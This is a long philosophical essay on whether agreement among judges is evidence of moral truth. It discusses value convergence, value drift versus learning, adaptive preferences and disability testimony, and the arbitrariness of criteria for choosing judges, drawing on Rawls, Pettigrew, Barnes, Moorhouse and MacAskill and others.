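Rhetoric and fear of dissent might also explain agreement among scientists. Hassan responds with J. L. Mackie's point that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle it. People who disagree about morality share some methods, such as analogies and thought experiments, but they disagree about how much these prove. Scientists also gain a reputation by overturning accepted views, so fear of dissent should affect them less. They have careers to protect too, so these are differences of degree, but the differences are large enough to make agreement in science better evidence than agreement in ethics.

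Michael Huemer, who defends realism, has argued against anti-realists that if disagreement would count against realism, agreement must count in its favour. Hassan rejects this symmetry, and thinks that convergence by itself is no evidence for realism. The arithmetic supports Huemer about the direction of the effect, because if disagreement would lower an investigator's confidence in her judges, agreement must raise it, though it may do so only slightly. Suppose judges who track value would agree 95% of the time and other judges 90% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability that the investigator's judges track value from 50% to 51%, while disagreement lowers it to 33%.

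Hassan also writes that the mere possibility of other explanations is enough to undermine Smith's argument, which is too strong. Witnesses might always have shared a taxi, yet detectives reasonably trust them when there is no sign that they did. How far other explanations weaken the argument depends on how likely they are, and to judge that we need the history of each change, which Hassan himself asks for at the end. He limits his claim to ordinary people, although he is sceptical about moral philosophers too.

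### The direction of moral change

Realists can reply that separate explanations involving taxes and charming speakers do not show why so many societies changed in the same direction. Hassan quotes several who argue this. Singer wrote in 1981 that moral thought had been moving since ancient times from concern for one's own group towards concern for everyone, and asked whether this was an accident or where reason leads. David Brink observed that when informed reflection changes people's attitudes to a practice, it nearly always changes them in the same way. Huemer cites changes concerning slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage, and thinks anti-realists would have to believe that their common direction was an enormous coincidence. In his view, slavery ended because it was unjust and people gradually overcame the biases that had kept them from seeing this.

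Hassan answers that one cause could also produce a broad trend without moral facts. His example is Friedrich Nietzsche's genealogy of European morality. Nietzsche claimed that oppressed people, who could not openly take revenge on their masters, unconsciously came to value equality and compassion because these values protected the weak and restrained the strong. Similar values would appeal to the people at the bottom of every hierarchical society. These values would also spread to new areas, such as wages and marriage, as people found more ways to use them.

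Nietzsche's story explains the direction of change, but Hassan offers no evidence that it is true. Shaun Nichols, whom Hassan also quotes, thinks that norms survive better when they fit people's emotions. He admits that there are too many good explanations of this kind and not enough historical evidence to choose between them. The lack of evidence is also a problem for Huemer, because he needs to show that the alternative explanations are unlikely.

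The number of countries that agree is also weaker evidence than it looks. Governments copy one another's laws, trade with one another and sometimes conquer one another, so a hundred countries that abolished slavery don't count as a hundred independent judges. World Values Survey data also show that countries have recently moved apart on many questions.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill on why values may not converge

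Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the most detailed recent case against expecting convergence. They ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, come to accept the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They consider a time after advanced AI, when people could reflect for much longer than today and change their own natures. They also assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best, so a small moral disagreement could mean losing most of what is valuable. Reaching one of those futures would therefore take much closer agreement than a hospital needs.

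They point out that nearly everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, but that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want a cure for malaria. They would disagree later, when technology could give people endless bliss while leaving them hardly any desires. Some present agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, while the United States government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

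Moorhouse and MacAskill's third point is that people have not yet reflected very much. They compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each of them went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

People whose values change at random tend to drift apart unless something pulls them back. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line and each repeatedly moves by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps, the typical distance between them is about 14, and after 10,000 steps it is about 141. If each person also moves a tenth of the way towards the same fixed point before every random step, the typical distance never exceeds about 3.2, however many steps they take. If reflection exerts a pull like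 this, more of it need not drive people apart. But the distance between them would be the same whether the fixed point was a moral truth or a prejudice they shared.

Huemer and others take moral progress as a sign that the pull comes from the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that modern people got their values from the same process they are praising, so it is not surprising that they approve of where it led. They offer three other explanations of the trend towards liberal values:

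- It may be one wave that depended on who industrialised first and who won the wars of the twentieth century.
- Industrial economies may reward liberal societies, in which case the trend could end when the economy changes.
- Global trade may give countries a reason to conform.

They add that progress is easy to overestimate. More than 70 billion land animals a year now die in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. And much past progress happened because people protested against their own mistreatment, which farmed animals cannot do.

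Their main argument is that if moral realism is true, the correct view will probably strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs are motivating in themselves, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them act against their own interests. If they aren't, people may learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who agrees that she ought to give to charity but doesn't.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if moral realism is true, people in the future are more likely to share the same correct beliefs about what is right. Judges who report those beliefs truthfully but don't act on them set a bad example, but they can still give good evidence to people who rely on their judgment. The evidence is compromised only when judges refuse to consider what is right.

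The other half supposes that realism is false. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then require everyone else to share your present preferences. That will not happen, because each person especially wants to avoid her own starvation. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. But people may favour different processes, and it is hard to see why a subjectivist should accept that one is objectively correct.

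Moorhouse and MacAskill then point to questions that reflection seems to leave open, which they call free parameters. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. Others would have to agree on the right theory of welfare, what else matters, and exactly how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Reflection also has free parameters of its own, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, and how far a person may move from her original views.

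Suppose two thoughtful people have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten ethical questions. They will agree on all ten only about 11% of the time, but they will typically agree on eight, which might be enough for a committee to settle its rules. This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement on everything, but a much weaker one against expecting agreement that severe pain is bad.

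They also compare three possibilities under good conditions: hardly any convergence, convergence among humans but not with aliens and AI systems, and broad convergence among all of them. They find convergence only among humans less plausible than many people do, because they think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed view. Something in the world would have to lead people to agree, such as better arguments for the correct view, or experiences whose goodness one can feel, as Rawlette believes. Agreement among very different minds would also be better evidence of correct values than agreement among humans, since human psychology could not explain it.

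Derek Parfit was more hopeful, and suggested that it is too early to give up on agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that people have practised secular moral reasoning for only a short time, because religion constrained moral inquiry as it once constrained science. This is a reply to people who infer from present disagreement that there are no moral facts. It does not address the argument from free parameters, because more time will not help if the remaining questions have no correct answers.

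Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if values don't converge, groups with different values could often make bargains that give each of them most of what it wants. Such bargains may be a good way to make collective decisions, but when judges agree on a rule because each gave something up, their agreement is poor evidence that the rule is right.

### Realism without convergence

Some moral disagreements seem likely to survive good reasoning. In a much-discussed example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett linked certain kinds of violence among white Southerners in the United States to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. They traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. John Doris and colleagues argue that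 the disagreement between North and South over such responses does not seem to come from ignorance of the facts. But they admit that their case is tentative, and few of the people involved have tried to make their moral views systematic.

McGrath, in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), argues that a realist can accept such cases. She sees no reason to believe that rational and informed people would agree if realism were true. By analogy, the number of fish in the sea at noon on 1 January 1900 was either odd or even, yet perfectly rational people with all the surviving evidence have no reason to agree on which. She thinks realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, such as the claim that people who knew all the moral facts would agree about them. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, similarly finds that arguments based on disagreement itself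 carry almost no weight against realism. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a related position, divergentism, which holds that moral claims can be true and relativism false even though deep disagreement is possible.

This makes realism easier to defend, but it does not help people who want to learn from judges. If good judges would agree 60% of the time, and bad judges just as often, an investigator who started at 50% should stay there after seeing them agree. A realist who expects moral knowledge to produce less agreement can also infer less from the agreement she finds.

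Realists may face another problem if people's judgements would not converge even under ideal conditions. *Normative realism* asks whether realists could then explain how those people are talking about the same property. When someone in London and someone in Dallas disagree about whether football players may pick up the ball and run with it, they are talking about different games. If two societies apply "good" to different things and no information would change either's view, a realist must explain why they aren't talking about different properties.

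### Simulated reflection

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether reflective equilibrium leads people to agree. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested a simplified version with a computer simulation. Each simulated person starts with opinions about some of seven sentences, which are connected by valid arguments. She picks a theory that fits her opinions, revises her opinions to fit the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. At each step she looks for the best balance of three aims: fit between theory and opinions (weighted at 55%), a theory with few principles and many consequences (35%), and staying close to her original opinions (10%).

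In Freivogel's example, someone starts out believing that a bystander may divert a trolley to save five people, but that nobody may push a man in front of it or frame an innocent person. She adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. Her opinions about pushing and framing fit this principle, but her opinion about diverting the trolley doesn't, so she gives it up.

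Out of 26,000 starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, in which the theory and the opinions match completely and no other combination scores higher. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The others led to several, because the person sometimes faced two equally good revisions and chose at random. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of people who faced the same arguments with different opinions and who each had a single result. Only 648 pairs (about 27%) reached the same equilibrium.

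Many other pairs could at least combine their final opinions without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from people making their own views consistent, because a pair counted as incompatible if either person's starting opinions were inconsistent.

In 30 further tests, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each set of arguments, and they typically led to only about 22 different results. He takes this as an answer to critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify any view. But in every test, each sentence was accepted in some result and rejected in another, so the method didn't rule out any single opinion.

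Freivogel presents these findings as good news for reflective equilibrium, and they do answer critics who expected no convergence at all. They are less encouraging for the inference from agreement to truth. The sentences in the main simulations are random placeholders with no content, so the simulated people had nothing to discover, yet 27% of the pairs still reached the same result. That figure can't be applied to real people, who think about more than seven sentences, but it illustrates how a shared method can produce agreement by itself. Freivogel thinks the preference for systematic theories is responsible. In his simulations, 57% of the final pairs were compatible when he raised the weight of this preference to 55%, compared with 23% when he lowered it to 10%, though the starting pairs differed too. Two philosophers may therefore agree partly because they both prefer systematic theories,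 and to that extent their agreement supports their theory only if systematic moral theories are more likely to be true.

A second simulation gives less reason to expect agreement. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who meet new cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or apply it less strictly. People who start with the same principles can make different choices and never return to agreement. The simulated people often diverged even with a lot to help them agree, such as shared intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts. The model also makes an equilibrium easier to reach than it would be in life.

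Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, contact between their members has probably helped. If they are right, judges who work alone will rarely agree, while judges who talk to one another will agree more often but amount to fewer independent judges. Talking is still worthwhile, because the professor may learn from the builder that her rule counts a disability twice. The manager can get some of the benefits of both by asking committee members to write down their verdicts and reasons before they meet. If the professor and the builder, who began on opposite sides, write down the same rule before the meeting, that is better evidence for the rule than a unanimous vote after it.

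## Telling learning from value drift

Twenty people who come to agree about life with paraplegia may have learnt how good it is. The drift objection is that ten years in a wheelchair may instead have changed what they care about, in much the same way for all of them. People whose standards have changed will usually approve of the change because they judge it by their new standards, so their approval is weak evidence that they have learnt anything.

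### Two people who exchange lives

Ruth spent twenty years building a company and wanted it to be the largest in its field. At forty-five she went to a monastery for a month's rest and never left. She says ambition had kept her from noticing her own life. Tom spent twenty years in the same monastery, left at forty-five and now runs a company. He says he had used contemplation to avoid any risk of failure. Each claims to have learnt what matters, and neither would go back.

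They can't both have learnt that their new way of life is better for everybody. Perhaps each has found the life that suits them. Perhaps each is right about the faults of the old life, having lived it for twenty years, but hasn't yet noticed the faults of the new one. Or perhaps people come to value whatever they happen to be doing. Mill would count both of their judgments, which would cancel out.

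An investigator who found many people like Ruth and Tom could tally preferences separately for each direction of change. Suppose 100 people moved from ambition to contemplation, and 90 of them now prefer contemplation. Another 100 moved the opposite way. If 90 of those prefer ambition, a habit of favouring one's latest life would explain both results. If only 60 do, 130 of the 200 people prefer contemplation, and a habit equally strong in both groups can't explain that. Contemplation may be better, or monasteries may be better than companies at winning people's loyalty.

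### Being glad afterwards

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) explains why a common defense of a choice, that you will be glad you made it, is bad reasoning. In one of his examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk, so she should clearly wait. But if she didn't wait, she would be glad she hadn't, because she would love her actual child too much to wish for a different one.

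Pettigrew finds two mistakes in the reasoning. It ignores what the person values now, and it makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a reader has no preference between a bleak novel and a frothy one. After reading the bleak novel, he would value having read it at 3 and having read the frothy one at 2. After reading the frothy novel, he would value having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 5. (The example is Pettigrew's, but the numbers are only for illustration.) He will be glad whichever he reads, so the choice should depend on how much he would value each novel after reading it, which is 9 for the frothy one and only 3 for the bleak one.

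Ruth's present preference has the same limitation. It shows how a contemplative ranks the two lives, but not how highly she would have valued her life as an executive if she had stayed one. To compare that with how highly she values her life now, an investigator would need a scale on which the numbers mean the same thing for both versions of Ruth. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such a scale is possible.

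Some people disapprove of what they have become or done. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. She knows that writing it will raise her literary standards, and that the book will meet her present standards but not the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. Her judgment would be more credible than Ruth's because it would go against the motive people have to think well of how they have spent their time.

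### Six causes of a change in values

Several things could have happened to Ruth in the monastery:

- She learnt new facts, for example that most companies like hers disappear soon after the founder leaves.
- She became acquainted with something new, such as what it is like to spend a morning without wanting anything.
- She reasoned better. She noticed that she had wanted money in order to have free time, and that she had never taken any.
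- She got used to silence, and offices now seem unbearably loud.
- Everyone she eats with admires contemplation and pities executives.
- Her company was failing, and the failure hurts less if the company never mattered.

A person can learn what to value from new facts, new firsthand experience and better reasoning. Habituation, social pressure and self-protection can change her values without giving her any reason to hold the new values, so changes that come only from them are drift.

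Real changes are rarely so clear-cut. Ruth may have needed months of habituation before she could notice anything in the silence, much as Hume's critic needs practice. The monks' admiration may have led her to try something she then found for herself to be good. New experience can also mislead, since two weeks in a monastery feel very different from a tenth winter there. And if Ruth's opinion changed through drift, she has no good grounds for it, but it could still be true.

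### Sour grapes

Philosophers have paid particular attention to self-protection. In 1983 Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, in which someone's wants adjust to what he can get without his being aware of it. Elster distinguished this from character planning, in which someone, such as a Stoic or a Buddhist, deliberately trains himself to want less.

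Elster criticized the utilitarian idea that society should give people what they want. On that view, the fox who doesn't want the grapes loses nothing when others keep them from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them. And if people adapted completely to everything, every policy would satisfy them equally, so a government couldn't use their wants to choose between policies.

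Suppose the builder says that walking matters less than he used to think. Elster would judge this change by how it came about. If the builder couldn't bear to think about what he had lost and unconsciously came to value it less, he is in the fox's position. If he found out by trial what he could still do and chose to care more about those things, he isn't. An advantage of this approach is that an investigator can ask how the change happened without first deciding whether paraplegia is bad for people. But the answer is hard to get, because the builder wouldn't have noticed an unconscious process either.

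The same suspicion applies to people without disabilities. A woman who narrowly failed to become a concert pianist may be sure that she would have hated the touring. The professor has never had the chance to live without walking, and she has accepted that too. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, rejects Elster's conditions for a rational preference because she thinks few of anyone's preferences would meet them.

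### Barnes's reply

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off. Having one "may be good for you, it may be bad for you", depending on what else is going on in your life. Much of her evidence comes from disabled people who say they value being disabled. Sceptics reply that these people have merely adapted.

She focuses on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, in which a preference is adaptive if limited options caused it to shift towards something worse. To call the builder's contentment adaptive, the professor must already believe that life with paraplegia is worse. But the builder's testimony was part of the evidence on that question. If the professor discards it because she is sure of the answer, she assumes what she needed to show.

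This reply works against anyone whose only ground for suspicion is that disability is obviously bad, but not against a sceptic with independent evidence about the process, such as evidence that newly injured patients change their minds fastest when they are most distressed. It also doesn't show that the builder has learnt something. If he said that his contentment must be knowledge because paraplegia is harmless, he would be making the professor's mistake in reverse.

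Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu have disputed Barnes's position. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes objects that they overlook the unusual epistemic circumstances of philosophical debates about disability. One such circumstance is prejudice. People who grew up thinking of disability as a tragedy will find it easy to believe that a happy disabled person is deceiving himself, but they rarely suspect this of other happy people. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes’ The Minority Body*, a third of the book's argument is that people have no good reason to dismiss disabled people's testimony.

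Prejudice is a good reason to believe the builder when he says that he values his life as it is. It gives less support to the claim that he is no worse off than he would have been without the fall, because he knows only his present life firsthand and has to estimate the other.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* separates two complaints that people often confuse. A preference may be a poor guide to how well someone's life is going, or to what others owe him. Suppose the library has no lift and the builder has stopped wanting to go upstairs. He may be right that he lives well without the upper floor, but his contentment doesn't show that the council owes him no lift. Someone who points this out isn't calling him irrational.

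### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a kind of change, which she calls aspiration, that differs from both sour grapes and the discovery of a fact. Gina, a student, is wondering whether to take a music appreciation course. She doesn't value classical music very much, but glimpses of something in it have made her dissatisfied with her own tastes. Her situation seems paradoxical, because if she knew what was good about the music, she would already value it, and if she doesn't know, it is hard to see what reason she has to take the course. Callard answers that Gina can act on a partial grasp of the value and improve that grasp as she goes.

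Ruth's story would fit this pattern if she had long suspected she was missing something and had gone to the monastery to find out what, but not if she had stayed only because nobody asked her to leave.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of the book, calls Callard's theory "more baffling than enlightening", partly because her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to do them. Most people who sign up for a music course already enjoy some of the music. This is a reasonable objection to how Callard describes aspirants, but they could also have ordinary desires and still be learning.

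The larger difficulty for anyone choosing judges is that a cult recruit could describe himself just as Gina does, as someone who has glimpsed something and worked hard to see more of it. And the builder never aspired to be paraplegic, though he may have learnt a great deal from it. Aspiration explains how a person can rationally seek a value she doesn't yet have, but an outsider still needs a way to check whether there was a real value to find.

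### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. When her values may change, he thinks she should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values these selves would give it. If she is unsure what will happen, she uses her present beliefs to estimate the probabilities.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She likes some independence, which police work hardly allows. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs, so she expects to care more about conformity if she joins the police. Suppose she now values life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6, but would come to value life in the police at 18. If her future self as a police officer gets a weight of w, and her past and present selves share the rest, the police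 career is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w. This is more than the 6 for conservation only if w is greater than ¼.

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights, but he offers considerations for setting them. Aneri might give more weight to selves who share many of her memories and beliefs, to past selves whose sacrifices benefit her now, or to selves whose values are close to her present ones. The last consideration explains his verdict about Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign up anyway, and should give his future self less weight the more fiercely that self would object.

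But a slave owner who expected to become an abolitionist could reason in the same way and sign a contract never to free anyone. Pettigrew could reply that morality forbids the contract whatever the weights are. That is surely right, but the slave owner still couldn't use the weights to work out which of his selves knew better. They aren't meant for that, because Pettigrew assumes for the purposes of the book that there is no single correct set of values, and asks how to choose fairly among the values a person has at different times.

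He also says that if there were correct values, a person could normally ignore her past opinions about value, because she would already have taken account of the evidence behind them. This assumes that her values changed through learning. If they drifted instead, her earlier opinions may contain something she has since lost, and she would be wise to reconsider them.

### Fearing drift and accepting it

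Writers on rationality and effective altruism forums have argued at length about whether people should try to keep their values from drifting. One, who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, worries that they care less about extreme inequality after seeing it every day. The writer hasn't come across any argument that inequality matters less, and attributes the change to getting used to it. Another answers that anyone who is still worried hasn't really changed values. That answer is too reassuring, because a person may keep worrying for years after she stops giving money away.

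The same critic thinks that fear of drift is only attachment to one's present values. People hold their values because of conditions in their lives, the critic argues, and it's fine for the values to change when the conditions do. An opponent replies that every value came from causes that might have been different, so if that were a reason not to protect a value, no value would be worth protecting. The reply is sound, though it doesn't show that people's current values are especially good. A third contributor tries to distinguish drift from other changes in values. On this account, a change caused by a cosmic ray rewiring someone's brain is drift, but being persuaded by a new moral argument isn't, because it brings people closer to what they would value under ideal conditions.

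They also disagree about the history of moral change. One writer does not believe it has been pure progress. He argues that human values come from evolution, from the religions and child-rearing customs of whichever cultures happened to succeed, and from a philosophical tradition that has not moved steadily towards agreement. Another writer replies that a mixture of progress and drift is still an improvement overall, unless the starting point is special in some way.

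Whether a society's values improve or worsen can depend on where they start. Suppose a society has answers to 100 moral questions. In each generation, drift reverses 5% of its answers at random, and learning corrects another 10% of the wrong ones. A society that starts with 60 right answers loses three to drift, but drift and learning together correct six wrong ones, so it ends up with 63. A society that starts with 80 loses four and gains three, so it slips to 79. Over many generations, both will settle at about 75. The optimist is therefore right about the first society and the pessimist about the second, but neither society can tell from its own opinions which of the two it is.

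### Four possible tests

People might ask whether the earlier self would have accepted the process that changed her. This helps with two of Pettigrew's examples. Bill has been a committed atheist all his life, but he is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, went to the Vatican for a weekend to look at art, returned each day to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and came to believe in God. When she is dying after a car accident, she calls for a priest too. Bill would always have rejected terror as a way of deciding what to believe, whereas Brenda would happily have agreed to spend a weekend looking at art. (Pettigrew explains the difference another way. He thinks that Bill's values have not changed at all, and that fear is tempting him to act against them.)

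However, some people reject processes that would teach them something. A man who thinks homosexuality is immoral may refuse to have dinner with the gay couple next door because he has seen such dinners make his friends more tolerant. By contrast, an eager recruit may agree in advance to every stage of his own indoctrination. Requiring the earlier self's consent protects people from changes they would have hated, but people may be poor judges of which changes would improve them.

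Another possible test is to tell the person what caused the change and see whether it survives. If the fox learns that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he may start wanting them again. A manager who has come to distrust a colleague may trust the colleague again when he discovers that a rival has been spreading rumours.

Someone whose preferences were simply replaced can still pass this test. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy imagine psychologists who randomly choose some undergraduates for a vampire to bite. Every student who is bitten later reports a richer and more meaningful life and has no wish to be human again. These students know that the bite caused their new preferences and don't mind, so they pass the test. Paul and Healy conclude that the bite replaced human preferences with vampire ones rather than revealing a hidden wish to be a vampire.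 The replaced preferences presumably include those the students would use to assess the bite. The test can also remove a value worth keeping, as when a student reads that compassion evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread and becomes less kind.

A researcher could instead check whether a change in values lasts after the experience ends. A young lawyer may come to believe that anyone who goes home at six lacks character, and drop the belief within three months of changing firms. Social pressure then probably explains the belief. But people also forget things they have learnt. A son who nursed his dying mother may have discovered how much small attentions matter to a sick person, and lost that knowledge after a few busy years. Value drift can also last, and a former cult member may still be afraid of outsiders long after she has left.

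People who have recovered from months of paralysis are an unusually useful test case, because they no longer need to console themselves for being unable to walk. If they still say that walking matters less than they thought before the paralysis, consolation is a poor explanation for their view. If they quickly return to their old opinion, they may have been consoling themselves while paralyzed, or they may now be adapting to good health.

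Researchers can also compare people who entered an experience by chance with people who chose it. Paul and Healy discuss the suspicion that studying economics makes students more selfish. Economics students might have been more selfish from the start. But if researchers assigned students to the course at random and those students became more selfish than the rest, the course must have caused the change.

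We still wouldn't know whether the course had indoctrinated the students or helped them make choices they had always wanted to make. Paul and Healy point out that both explanations predict the same difference between the groups. Researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and randomise separately among the selfish, the unselfish and those in between. That would show whom the course affects, but not how. The students' own accounts wouldn't settle the question, since people who have been indoctrinated may sincerely report that they have been educated.

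Paul and Healy add that if an experience replaces people's core preferences, the treated group in effect becomes a different population, and the control group no longer matches it. This seems right if researchers want to know how the same selves responded. But the control group still shows what would have happened without the course, so researchers can use it to show that the course caused the change.

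When people who chose an experience change more than people who were forced into it, they may have learned something rather than drifted, because some values may be accessible only to people who are willing to look for them. For example, a student who chose a music class may learn to hear a great deal in a string quartet, while a classmate who is there against his will may only be bored.

The builder came to his experience by accident, so he was not drawn to it. The manager should still ask him what he noticed, as well as what he now prefers. If the builder says that bladder infections have bothered him more than the wheelchair, and that he stopped thinking about stairs once he had moved to a bungalow, the manager can check both points with other patients. But if he can say only that walking no longer seems important, the manager can't tell whether he has learnt this or merely got used to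 not walking.

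## Whether the choice of judges is arbitrary

Suppose nine people offer to advise the hospital on whether life with paraplegia is about as good as life without it. Three of them pass a demanding test of reasoning but have never been paralysed, and all answer no. Three have lived both with and without paraplegia but fail the test, and all answer yes. The last three pass the test and have lived both ways, and two answer no and one answers yes.

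| Who may vote | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who passes the reasoning test | 5 | 1 |
| Anyone with the experience | 2 | 4 |
| Only people with both | 2 | 1 |
| All nine | 5 | 4 |

Nobody changes their mind from one row to the next. If the manager already wants a yes, he can get it by requiring experience, and he can sincerely say that he is listening to the people who know.

The manager could weight the votes instead of excluding anyone. Suppose a vote gets one point if the voter passes the reasoning test and two if she has the experience, so someone with both gets three. The vote is then tied at nine points each. The answer becomes no if experience counts for slightly less than twice as much as reasoning, and yes if it counts for slightly more. The pass mark matters too. Two people with both qualifications answered no. If one of them passed the test by a single mark, the manager could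 make the test a little harder, which would remove her from the most demanding panel and leave it split one to one.

### Rawls's defence of his criteria

Rawls denies that his criteria for judges are arbitrary. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he says he chose each one because it helps people come to know things. Intelligence helps in every kind of inquiry, and people who know more are more likely to find out more. He contrasts his criteria with those of ideologies, which claim that only a particular race, class or institution knows what is true and just. Belonging to such a group has "no known connection with coming to know", whereas people everywhere can have the traits on his list.

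Experience of paraplegia is obviously connected with knowing what paraplegia is like, even if it resembles membership of a group in that most people don't have it and can't easily get it. It also gives the builder no special authority about dementia or taxes. Someone who claims that a race or a class has a monopoly on justice will not accept such limits. The manager can therefore ask whether a group's supposed advantage disappears when the subject changes.

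Rawls's defence justifies excluding criteria such as race, but the manager can't use it to choose a row of the table, because reasoning and experience both help people to know things. Rawls wants judges to have both, but only to "a certain requisite degree", and he doesn't say how to work out that degree or how to weigh one against the other.

### How neutral the criteria are

Rawls is more cautious about his criterion of sympathetic knowledge than about his intellectual criteria. He writes that intellectual abilities and virtues are "found" to help with inquiry of every type, but that the habits behind sympathetic knowledge are "believed to be necessary" for fair decisions. We can check whether intelligent people do better at chemistry, but not whether sympathetic people decide more fairly, because nobody has a list of fair decisions to compare theirs with.

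Part of sympathetic knowledge is being accurate about what an interest means to the people who have it. If the professor thinks that patients hardly mind bladder infections, she is factually mistaken. But Rawls's demand for equal care is closer to a moral principle, as the Athenian slave owner could point out. To exclude the slave owner for failing to meet it, Rawls must either say that the slave owner has failed to see something or admit to excluding him for his values.

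Openness seems safer, because scientists who ignore evidence do worse than those who don't, but it may not always help in ethics. If a clever argument would make someone seriously reconsider whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, that person does not seem better placed to know the answer than someone who wouldn't reconsider.

Rawls also requires a reasonable person to be willing to use inductive logic to decide what to believe. On a strict reading, a nun who opposes euthanasia because of her faith, and who freely agrees that no inductive evidence supports that faith, is not a competent judge. Yet Rawls says later in the same paper that having religious beliefs is not unjust, and that people need evidence only when they act on a belief in a way that substantially interferes with others. He could reply that a judge's decisions do interfere with others, so the stricter standard applies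 to her. That may be a good rule for people of different faiths who have to live together, but it is a view about fairness, and the nun could reject it without making any mistake about how people come to know things.

Alican thinks that Rawls's results were too doctrinaire from the start for a method that promised objectivity. The case of the Inquisition lends this complaint some support. Rawls condemns the inquisitors because their belief about heretics had no inductive support, but his tests for judges would already have excluded anyone who rejected that standard. The panel's agreement with his principle would therefore be less impressive than it looked. I would still rather be judged by Rawls's panel than by the inquisitors, but partly for moral reasons.

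### Enoch's watch

Rawls assumes there is something to know when he appeals to what helps people come to know things. This assumption fits the evidential reading, on which good judges detect what is valuable. A choice of judges is harder to defend on the constitutive reading, on which their endorsement makes things valuable. David Enoch explained the difficulty in "Why Idealize?" (2005).

Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on her watch and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. But suppose the time were whatever her watch showed. If the battery ran down and the hands stopped at noon, it would be noon until she charged it. The watch could never be wrong, so she couldn't make it more accurate.

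A constitutive theorist normally wants the judges to be well informed, calm and free of bias, and Enoch asks why. The theorist cannot answer that such judges are more likely to be right about what is valuable, because on her view there is nothing to be right about until they have responded. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Enoch considers three other answers, mostly about theories on which a person's good depends on her desires.

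The theorist might say that idealising gives better results, because people often want things only out of ignorance. Enoch accepts this but thinks that a theory needs more in its favour than the right results, since many theories could give the same results.

She might point out that people idealise in ordinary life. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent value to detect. So the practice doesn't support a theory on which there is no such value.

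Finally, she might say that she is revising the ordinary idea of value and keeping only the parts she can defend. Enoch concedes that his argument does not undermine a theory of this kind. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, many of the best-known defenders of idealisation offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Enoch's argument presents everyone else with a dilemma. If a person's actual desires determine what is good for her, the theory is simple but often gives absurd answers. If her idealised desires determine it, the answers improve, but only someone who believes in independent values has a good reason to idealise. His argument implies that a constitutive theorist has no good reason to choose one of the nine candidates in the table over another, though she may like one of the answers better.

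### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel replies that idealisation does track an independent fact, but that this fact is about what an option would be like, not about value.

He compares it to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions help her find out what each flavour is like. The testers don't need to believe that she ought to prefer a particular flavour. They can also run the test blind, so that nobody can adjust it to get a particular winner.

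In the same way, Sobel argues, a person who wants something she misunderstands wants it only as she falsely imagines it. If she would still want it after learning what it is like, she really wants it. So theorists who base a person's good on her desires have their own reason to prefer informed desires.

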